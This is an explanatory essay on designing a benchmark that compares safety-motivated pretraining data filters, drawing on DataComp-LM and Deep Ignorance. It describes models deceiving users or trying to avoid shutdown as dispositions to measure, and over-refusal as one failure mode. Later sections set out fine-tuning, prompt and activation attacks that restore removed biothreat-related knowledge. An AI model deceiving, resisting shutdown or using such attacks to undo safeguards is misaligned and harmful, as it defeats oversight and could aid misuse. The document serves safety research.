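# Designing a fixed-recipe benchmark for safety-relevant pretraining data interventions

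## What a fixed-recipe benchmark for safety data would test

A large language model gets nearly all of its knowledge, and some of its habits, from its training text. In a fixed-recipe data benchmark, every entrant starts from the same pool of documents and uses the same model, training code and settings, so entrants compete only on which text they choose. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a benchmark for general ability. No one appears to have published a counterpart for safety, which would reward entries whose models lacked dangerous knowledge or behaved better, while losing little ordinary ability.

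Developers already alter their training data for safety reasons. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and sensitive personal information, and says future filters will target individual kinds of harm. Outsiders can rarely tell how well such measures work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviewed several leading developers' disclosures about their filtering and found no precise account of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

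### How developers train a model

Software first splits text into tokens, short pieces such as common words, parts of rarer words or punctuation marks. Documents in the DataComp-LM pool average about 1,200 tokens.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model works through a very large body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training code then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came. The quantity that falls during training is the loss,

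L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. Nobody marks the documents as true, useful or dangerous. A paper on virus transmission and a recipe for bread get the same treatment.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A short stage after that taught the models to handle longer documents.

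*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Some developers call it annealing. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the text usually gets better or more specialised in this phase, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, drops towards zero. Midtraining can also overlap with post-training. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into its midtraining data. A benchmark would therefore have to say which kinds of document entrants may use at each stage.

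The result so far is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, in three steps for Olmo 3. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of answers in which one was better (preference tuning), and finally was rewarded for correctly solving problems whose solutions a program could check (reinforcement learning). *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages for a newer model. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. Pretraining accounted for about 97% of the tokens behind the smaller Olmo 3 model, going by the token counts in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

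Anyone can download the weights (parameters) of an open-weight model and run or modify it. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from fine-tuning them (training them further on a modest amount of new text). Some developers publish more than the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists five axes of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values. The organisers of a data benchmark need most of these to be open, because entrants have to see the data pool and run the recipe themselves.

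### Why the recipe has to stay fixed

A model's score on a test is a function Y(D, R) of its training data D and its recipe R, which covers everything else about how the developer made the model, including its size, number of training tokens, settings, and post-training. If two models share R and differ in D, the difference in their scores, Y(D₁, R) − Y(D₀, R), is due to the data. The control in this experiment is a reference model trained with the same recipe on D₀, the pool with no safety intervention.

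Suppose two papers each test whether a change to the data makes a model more honest, but R changes as well. Paper A removes stories about deceitful machines, while Paper B adds stories about honest ones.

| | Paper A: removes stories | Paper B: adds stories |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Post-training | Imitation only | Imitation and preference tuning |
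| Deceptive answers, as published | 20% | 10% |
| Deceptive answers with the same recipe and unchanged data (unpublished) | 40% | 8% |

A reader who has only the published row will conclude that adding stories works twice as well as removing them. The last row shows that removing stories halved the rate of deception and adding them raised it slightly. Paper B's model looked more honest because it was larger or because of its preference tuning. Publishing the last row would correct the mistake, but finding out whether removal works on a model of 7 billion parameters would still require running both interventions through one recipe.

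Real papers raise the same difficulty. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models made them choose harmful actions much less often. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested documents from the same collection on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It compared three versions: one trained on documents about good AI behaviour, one on documents about bad behaviour, and one on neither. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the earlier paper. In more realistic tests, where the model acted as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly.

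Each team's comparison among its own models is sound, but comparisons between the two papers are harder to interpret. OpenAI used a different model, and its post-training rewarded correct mathematics and code and contained no safety training. It used about 340 million tokens of these documents, while Tice and colleagues' main runs used about 5.5 billion. It also ran its own tests. Any of these differences could explain why the effect faded, and OpenAI mentions the amount of data and the stage of training at which it was added as possible reasons.

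Even with a fixed recipe, two runs on identical data differ a little, because a random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.56 percentage points across training seeds on a set of ability tests, for models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. A gap of half a point between two entries could easily be due to chance. Scores for behaviour may vary more or less than this; Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat their runs with other seeds.

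A more serious objection is that the result may hold only for the recipe used. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version was better. They explain this with a simplified case in which one training step with learning rate η changes the test loss by roughly −ηa + ½η²c, where a measures how well the training data move the model towards lower test loss and c depends on the curvature of the loss. The first term determines which dataset is better when η is small, but the second can reverse the order when η is larger.

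Wang and colleagues conclude that a single shared configuration is less fair than it looks, since real developers tune their settings to their data. They propose training small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from larger models with tuned settings. Li and colleagues' experiments, however, suggested that improvements to a dataset are largely independent of the settings, so it is unclear how often tuning would change the rankings in practice. The low-learning-rate method would also be hard to apply to safety, because it ranks datasets by loss, and a small model that has barely changed during training may be too weak to show any disposition worth measuring.

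A result can also be due to the data without being due to the topic that the entrant removed. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, and they filled the space with repeats of documents they had kept. Their filtered model therefore saw both less text about AI and more repetition. A second control, which removes the same amount of text at random and refills the space in the same way, would separate the two effects.

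### Why knowledge and dispositions need separate scores

People who change training data for safety usually want either to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model, such as techniques that would help someone build a biological weapon, or to influence what the model does when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives a user or tries to avoid being shut down. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Disposition is another word for propensity.

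Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard model from educational testing. A system of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More ability always helps. For a propensity, each task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the probability of success is proportional to

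σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

This curve is high between the two limits and low on either side. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system would gamble on the $500 and an overcautious one would take the $10, so both do badly. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first.

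A model can also refuse too much or too little. If it refuses nothing, it will help a poisoner, and if it refuses everything, it can't help a nurse who asks about doses. Hazardous knowledge is simpler to score, because less is better until the model scores no higher than chance.

Averaging the two scores would hide the differences that matter most. Suppose one entry's model has all the hazardous knowledge but always refuses to share it, and another entry's model has none but always tries to help. Both would get half marks, and neither would give a dangerous answer in an ordinary test. But fine-tuning can remove the first model's refusals, while the second becomes a problem once a user supplies the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied this way.

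The same change of data may also affect a model's knowledge and its dispositions differently. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and fails for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. They offer this conjecture to reconcile their success with earlier studies, in which models trained on text cleaned of toxic material were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, however, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that refusal training worked better on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out talk of AI did improve their models' choices, though adding good examples improved them more. Nobody can yet predict a disposition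 score from a knowledge score, so a benchmark has to measure both.

A model's lack of ability can distort measurements of its dispositions. A model that cannot follow a scenario may pick the harmless option by accident, or fail at a deception it was disposed to attempt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) therefore gives every model eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, to check that differences in misbehaviour do not simply reflect damaged ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make their questions easy enough that ability should not limit the answers.

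### The four measurements

An entry would need a score on each of the following.

- The forget domain is the knowledge or ability that an intervention aims to keep out of the model. The score is the model's accuracy on questions about it, which should fall from the reference model's level towards that of random guessing.
- Disposition is how the model tends to act when it could act otherwise. One measure is how often it picks the harmful or dishonest action in scenarios that also offer an acceptable one, both before and after a post-training stage that all entries share.
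- Tamper resistance is how far these safety properties survive changes to the weights, fine-tuning above all. For the forget domain, testers can express it as the amount of training an attacker needs to bring the model back to the reference model's score.
- Capability cost is the loss, relative to the reference model, on the retain domain, meaning everything that the intervention should leave intact. The tests should cover the forget domain's close neighbours, where an imprecise filter is likely to do the most damage. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medicine, tested biology separately for this reason.

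All four scores have to come from the same trained model, because a dataset that does well on one may do badly on another. Existing studies measure only some of the four. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge, tamper resistance and loss of capability, but they did not score dispositions, and their models had no assistant training. Tice and colleagues measured dispositions and loss of capability, but had no forget domain.

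## DataComp-LM: a competition in which only the data varies

DataComp-LM, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, is the nearest thing to such a benchmark. Its organisers list safety among the things they left out, but its data pool, fixed training code and range of training scales solve several problems that a safety benchmark would also face.

### An entry from start to finish

An entrant first chooses one of five scales. The scale determines the model's size, the number of training tokens, and the amount of text the entrant can select from.

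| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | H100 hours | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 1B-5x | 1.4 billion | 144 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1,200 | 8.20 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
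| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

In the scale names, 1x means 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio for a given amount of compute. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The standard approximation C = 6ND gives the number of FLOPs, C, needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. The H100 is an Nvidia chip.

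The entrant then builds a training set in one of two tracks. In the filtering track, all the text must come from the pool for the chosen scale. These pools are random subsets of DCLM-Pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion web documents that the Common Crawl archive gathered before 2023. In the mixing track, entrants can combine text from many sources, such as the pool, Wikipedia, the programming forum Stack Overflow and their own web crawls.

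Each pool has about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on, so an entrant can discard about 98% of it and still have enough text for one pass. Li and colleagues discarded slightly more than that when they built their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Simple rules about features such as language, length and repetition removed about 80% of the original documents. Removing duplicates took out another 6%, and a trained classifier that scored the remaining pages for quality took out another 12%, leaving 1.4%.

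Next, the entrant trains a model with the organisers' code. The model is a standard transformer, like GPT-2 and Llama, and the organisers set the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for each scale. Entrants may not change the training or evaluation code.

Finally, the evaluation code tests the base model on 53 tasks, including question answering, coding and common-sense reasoning. The benchmark reports three main numbers. One is accuracy on MMLU, a widely used exam of four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The other two, CORE and EXTENDED, are averages over 22 tasks and all 53 tasks. Before averaging, the code rescales accuracy on each task to

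(a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of random guessing. Guessing therefore scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, which the paper prints as 100. On four-choice questions, 35% becomes 0.13 and 44% becomes 0.25, so a gain that looks modest in raw accuracy nearly doubles the part that guessing can't explain.

Web text often contains test questions, and a model that has seen them in training may score well without having learned the subject. Entrants are not allowed to build their training sets from the evaluation data. The organisers left overlapping text in the pool, but they released tools for finding it, ask every entrant to report how much a dataset contains, and plan to check the highest-scoring entries. When they removed pages containing MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline and trained again, the score did not fall.

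### How much the choice of data mattered

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments to give entrants a starting point. At the 1B-1x scale, their reproduction of RefinedWeb, an existing dataset cleaned with simple rules, scored 27.5 on CORE. They then tried several ways of selecting its best pages. Ranking pages by the links between them lowered the score to 26.1, while asking a language model to judge each page raised it to 28.6. The best method, at 30.2, was a small fastText classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. The examples of good text used to train it were answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

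How the team built the filtering classifier made a large difference. MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% among 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 280 billion tokens. People's judgements of quality helped little in finding text that made better models.

Text extraction, an apparently minor step, mattered about as much as the filter. Many public datasets use the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies for each web page. Extracting the text from the page's HTML instead raised CORE from 20.7 to 24.1 at the 1B-1x scale. A safety benchmark should therefore hand out text that the organisers have already extracted. Otherwise an entrant could use better extraction to offset the capability lost to a crude safety filter, and the filter would seem less harmful than it was.

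In a much longer run of 2.6 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline reached 64% on MMLU. This was 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open training data, and took 40% less compute. Today's models are far ahead of both, but the comparison still shows how much data selection alone can achieve.

The smaller scales are useful only if they predict results at the larger ones. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets' CORE scores at 7B-1x with their scores from smaller runs. The correlation was 0.885 for 400M-1x and 0.919 for 1B-1x. The paper calls these rank correlations, but they are Pearson coefficients, which measure how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. Either way, a team could discard weak ideas at 26 chip hours each before starting a run of 3,700.

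### The image benchmark it came from, and its successor

The design comes from *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Its pool contains 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl. Entrants filter the pool or bring their own data, train a model at one of four scales, and test it on 38 tasks. The organisers also kept three test sets secret for a year so that entrants could not tune their data to them.

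The original DataComp fixes the number of image-text pairs a model sees in training and lets entrants decide how many distinct ones to keep. At the largest scale, the model sees a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs twice and one of 3.2 billion four times. The best filter kept only 1.4 billion pairs, yet it raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 72.3% to 79.2%.

Gadre and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between pairs of scales. That is good agreement, but serious mistakes about individual entries are still possible. The filter that won at the largest scale came fourth of seven at the smallest, with an average score of 0.144 against the leader's 0.173. A team with money for only one large run might have passed over this filter because of its small-scale rank.

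*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026), the third benchmark in the family, extended the design to vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Its 160 datasets total 6 trillion tokens and include captioned images, documents that mix pictures with text, plain text, and instructions with answers. Entrants can filter, mix, reformat or resample these data to train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on budgets of 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. Up to 52 tests in nine domains measure the trained models' performance.

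Farina and colleagues concluded that mixing matters more than filtering. The advantage of instruction-heavy mixtures over caption-heavy ones widened as the models grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their best dataset scored 63.6% on a core set of 33 tasks, 5.4 points above the result for FineVision, previously the strongest open dataset.

The DataComp-LM results were the opposite. Adding sources such as Wikipedia improved weaker web datasets but made Li and colleagues' best filtered set worse. The starting material probably explains much of the difference, since raw web pages contain a lot of junk for a filter to remove, while the 160 datasets had mostly been curated already. Whether removing or adding text works better therefore seems to depend on the pool, and the same may be true for safety. Tice and colleagues' finding that good examples of AI behaviour helped more than filtering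 came from one pool and one recipe. A safety benchmark would need separate tracks for removing and adding text, and its designers should not assume that a result from one pool will hold in another.

### Which parts carry over to safety

The basic comparison carries over unchanged. Evidence from the image benchmark makes the single recipe somewhat less worrying, though all of it concerns ability. Gadre and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of training steps, which had little effect on how their datasets ranked. Their best dataset also beat its rivals when they trained two smaller kinds of model on it.

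DataComp's organisers removed about 19% of their downloaded images and captions as unsafe before anyone entered. Doing the same for a safety benchmark would remove the material that entrants are supposed to deal with. DCLM-Pool is unfiltered and so a better starting point, though publishing a pool known to contain dangerous text raises other problems.

A pool also has to be large enough for entrants to replace what they remove. Otherwise they have to repeat documents, as Tice and colleagues did. Selecting for quality removes most of the surplus from a pool 57 times the training budget. If the surviving 1.4% of documents are of average length, they contain slightly less than one training budget of tokens, and any safety filter applied afterwards would force repetition. The organisers could instead apply one quality filter to the whole of DCLM-Pool and give entrants the result. By the same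 rough calculation, that would yield more than 3 trillion tokens, about 12 times what the largest scale uses. It would also stop entrants from competing on general quality, which DataComp-LM already measures.

The choice of quality filter would also affect the results, though. If a classifier scores clear explanations highly, the filtered text may contain a larger share of technical writing, some of it hazardous, than the raw web does. The reference model has to train on text passed through the same filter, or the comparison will mix the filter's effect with the intervention's.

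#### Small models may have nothing to forget

The high correlations between scales are only limited evidence that safety results in small models would predict those in large ones. Li and colleagues chose the 22 CORE tasks because they give a steady signal even in small models. Hazardous knowledge is specialised, so a small model may never acquire it, whether or not its data is filtered.

Suppose the forget domain has a test of 500 four-choice questions, and the reference model gets 30% right. A perfect intervention would lower this to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The standard error of the difference between the two models is about 2.8 points if their errors are independent, so even this 5-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the reference model got 45% right, a perfect intervention would lower the score by 20 points, about seven standard errors.

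Organisers could respond by using more questions, or easier ones from the same field. They could also measure loss on forget-domain text, which may show differences before a model can answer any questions. In any case, they would have to repeat Li and colleagues' test with safety scores, running the same ten or so interventions at several scales and checking whether their ranking holds. The small scales may be useless for measuring dispositions, since a 412-million-parameter model can hardly follow the scenarios.

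#### One average would reward the wrong things

In DataComp-LM, a higher score is better on every task, so averaging the scores is reasonable. On a safety benchmark, scores in the forget domain should fall while all other scores stay high. Some ability tests overlap with likely forget domains. For instance, MMLU has a virology section, and a model that had lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses would probably lose points there.

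Reversing the sign of the forget-domain score before averaging does not help much. In this made-up example, the second column gives the share of the reference model's above-chance knowledge that the intervention removed, and the third gives the share of its general ability that remained.

| Entry | Knowledge removed | Ability kept | Average, equal weights | Average, ability counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
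| Strict filter | 95% | 90% | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| Mild filter | 70% | 99% | 84.5 | 91.8 |
| No filter | 0% | 100% | 50 | 75 |
| Random text | 100% | 0% | 50 | 25 |

If knowledge removed and ability kept count equally, the strict filter wins easily, but the mild filter wins if ability counts three times as much. Equal weights also give doing nothing the same score as training the model on gibberish. No choice of weights is correct for everyone, because a developer worried about biological weapons will accept a larger loss of ability than one worried about rude language. The benchmark should therefore publish the two numbers separately. If it needs a winner, it could rank entries by knowledge removed among those that lose no more than a stated amount of ability.

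Even among ability tests, an average can hide opposite trends on individual tests. Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average over all their datasets, yet on some datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do worse. They also tested how models classified faces, but did not include those results in the average. Adding external data often raised accuracy, but some of the external data that entrants might bring increased the risk of misclassifying people.

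#### The rule on test contamination changes meaning

Removing training text that overlaps with the tests is good practice when the goal is a high score, but in the forget domain it would let entrants cheat. An entrant could delete only the pages containing the answers to the test questions and leave the rest of the dangerous subject in place. The model would then do badly on the test but retain most of the knowledge the test was meant to sample. Entrants should therefore check for overlap only with the ability tests, and the organisers should keep the forget-domain questions secret, following the precedent of DataComp's secret test sets.

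#### The benchmark cannot stop at the base model

DataComp-LM tests base models without fine-tuning. That is enough for the knowledge score, since a multiple-choice test needs only the probability the model gives each answer. But most people use models after post-training, which may shrink or remove a difference in behaviour between two base models.

Li and colleagues did train their best model to follow instructions, but in an experiment outside the competition. The same issue comes up for ability. *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project description from EuroHPC JU, the European body that provided supercomputer time for the newest benchmark, includes the question of whether the benefits of better data survive instruction tuning.

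The organisers would therefore also have to freeze the shared post-training stage, using the same examples in the same order for every entry. They would have to decide how much safety training to include, because a lot of refusal training could make all the entries look alike, but few developers would release models that had none. Web filters like Li and colleagues' select text that resembles answers to instructions, so some base models will already behave partly like assistants before post-training. This is another reason to score dispositions both before and after that stage.

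## Deep Ignorance: models trained without biothreat-related text

Deep Ignorance (O'Brien et al., released in August 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026) studied hazardous knowledge with the same kind of control as DataComp-LM. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch with identical settings and varied only the filter that removed text related to biological threats.

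### The recipe and the filter

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens from a version of DataComp-LM's filtered dataset with fewer duplicates, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. Half of the midtraining text was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and instructions with answers. The team included a lot of scientific text so that the reference model would learn some hazardous knowledge. They trained the reference model only until it passed 50% on a public test of that knowledge, then spent the rest of their computing budget on filtered versions.

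The filter's first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To build it, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract specialised terms from about 15,000 papers on threat-related biology and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. The terms came from the same collection of papers as the test questions, which entrants in a competition could exploit. The first stage flags any document containing two or more of the terms, which takes only a text search on ordinary processors. In a trial on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related.

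The second stage is meant to keep some of the harmless documents that the blocklist flagged. The team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to classify text and used it to score each flagged document. They removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even weak evidence was enough for removal. The model's 198,184 training examples included papers that Llama had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, since hazardous facts on the web may not be written like a scientific paper.

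The strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter also used the blocklist alone for pretraining but added the classifier for midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. To keep the amount of science similar, the team replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones went through a little of their text twice.

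Running both stages on all the text, including Llama's part in preparing them, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model. The weak filter added 0.61%. These percentages count arithmetic operations, but organisers pay for chip time. O'Brien and colleagues report that the full filtering run used 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half. That is up to 2,900 chip hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model. Several models can share one filtering run, however.

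### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

The public test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,273 four-choice questions. A test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous to publish, so experts wrote questions about related subjects that are harmless in themselves. One asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model that can't answer such questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge, but the test does not check this directly. It also doesn't cover other skills that a real attempt might require, such as interpreting images or using tools.

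A model can answer many of the questions correctly without using any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, probably because question writers add detail to make the correct answer precise. The reference model scored 53%, only 7 percentage points higher. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the four choices without the question.

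The team corrected for this in two ways. First, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the choices alone, leaving a "robust" set of 868. This only partly solves the problem. Going by the published percentages, the same three models would still get 27% to 34% of the robust questions right from the choices alone, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The second correction was a cloze version, in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The test code takes each answer separately and computes

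s = (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability that the model gives to token aₜ after the question and the tokens before it. The answer with the highest s counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the choices, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076. This format is harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, fell from 72% on the full test to 46%.

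### How much the filters removed, and at what cost

EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives scores for most of the models. The extra-weak filter in the table used both stages throughout, with a threshold of 0.5, and removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents. Circuit breaking, a post-training method the team used for comparison, trains the model to scramble its own internal activations when it processes hazardous text. For the model in the last row, the team also disturbed those activations during training to make the safeguard harder to defeat.

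| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (reference model) | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| No filter, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| No filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |

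Random guessing scores 25% in the first two columns. Both main filters brought the model down to about that level on the cloze version, but not on the robust questions. The weak filter removed 84% of the reference model's above-chance score on the cloze version and half of it on the robust questions. The strong filter removed all of it on the cloze version and 42% on the robust questions. If a benchmark included only one of these formats, the same filter could appear half effective or completely effective, depending on which format was chosen.

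The weak and strong filters are also hard to rank. The weak filter did better on the robust questions and the strong filter did better on the cloze version, but both differences are within about 1.3 standard errors, given the number of questions. The extra-weak filter is easier to distinguish from the other two. It removed about 60% of the above-chance cloze score by discarding about 1% of pretraining documents, which suggests that a more precise filter could achieve much of the effect while removing far less text.

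The filtered models' low scores seem to come from a lack of knowledge rather than from training on fewer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained the reference model and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after filtering them with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

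Filtering barely reduced general ability. The average in the table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. The weak filter raised this average by 1.8 points, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The reference model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during midtraining, so scores on this test can change a lot for reasons unrelated to biothreats. The gain is therefore poor evidence that filtering helps. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points.

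The effect of filtering on harmless biology knowledge is less clear. The team scored high-school and college biology separately, as knowledge a filter should leave alone, and described the effects on general tests as minor. However, their finding of no net loss covers only abilities outside biology. They also left virology and medical genetics out of both the biology and non-biology scores, because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. A doctor or vaccine researcher would notice a loss in those subjects first, so a benchmark should report them separately.

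The filters removed some text that had nothing to do with biological threats. Random samples of the midtraining text removed by the weak filter include a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19 and a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false positive rate, which they did not measure on the real training data.

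### Prompting and fine-tuning attacks

The table gives little reason to prefer filtering to circuit breaking, which takes less compute because it needs no new pretraining run. Neither method was consistently better against attacks through the prompt. Circuit breaking held up better when the attacker showed the model 16 questions with their answers before asking the real one. Filtering held up better on average against an algorithm that searched for a string of characters that made the model answer correctly when placed before any question.

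Filtering held up better than circuit breaking under fine-tuning. Deep Ignorance fine-tuned each model on the WMDP collection of threat-related papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It ran this attack four times per model, twice updating all the parameters and twice using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The model with circuit breaking soon scored as well as the reference model. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored noticeably below the reference model at the end of the attack. Earlier studies of models this large had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer.

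Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles restored the hazardous knowledge of the model trained with circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Ordinary users often fine-tune open-weight models, so a safeguard they can remove by accident offers little protection. A benchmark that tested models only as released would have missed the main advantage of filtering.

One attack, which directly altered the model's internal activations, did work fairly well on the filtered models. It raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. Deep Ignorance suggests that the attack may have brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, this is another reason to run every attack in both formats.

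An attacker might also train on the documents the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the 80,000 midtraining documents their classifier scored highest, and the model's scores rose less than with the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers. They expect the difference to shrink if the attacker has everything the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate the computing cost of reversing this filter at under $100. O'Brien and colleagues hope that good text to train on will be hard to find. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of dangerous material might be harder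 to assemble. But their argument here is conjecture, because nobody has measured how much effort a useful collection takes.

The way recovery is measured matters as much as the length of the attack. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is roughly one three-thousandth of what the Deep Ignorance models were trained on without catching up. The two studies also differed in subject, model and filter, but the difference in measures may explain much of the gap. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes far less training than learning the facts needed to answer exam questions. Claims about tamper resistance are therefore hard to compare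 across studies unless the attack and the measure are the same.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger intervention. Every 50 pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about 20-fold, with little loss of general ability. Because this intervention changes the training procedure, a benchmark with a fixed recipe would have to exclude it or give it a separate track.

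### Attempts to add false information

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model wrong facts helps more than leaving facts out. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the dangerous content with a jumble of high-school cell biology. They then mixed each version into the midtraining data of a strongly filtered model.

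Neither worked well. The models seemed to learn slightly more slowly during fine-tuning attacks, but the false documents often raised their scores on the hazardous-knowledge test. Deep Ignorance offers two possible explanations. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and the errors may not have taught any consistent false belief, because Claude rewrote each paper separately.

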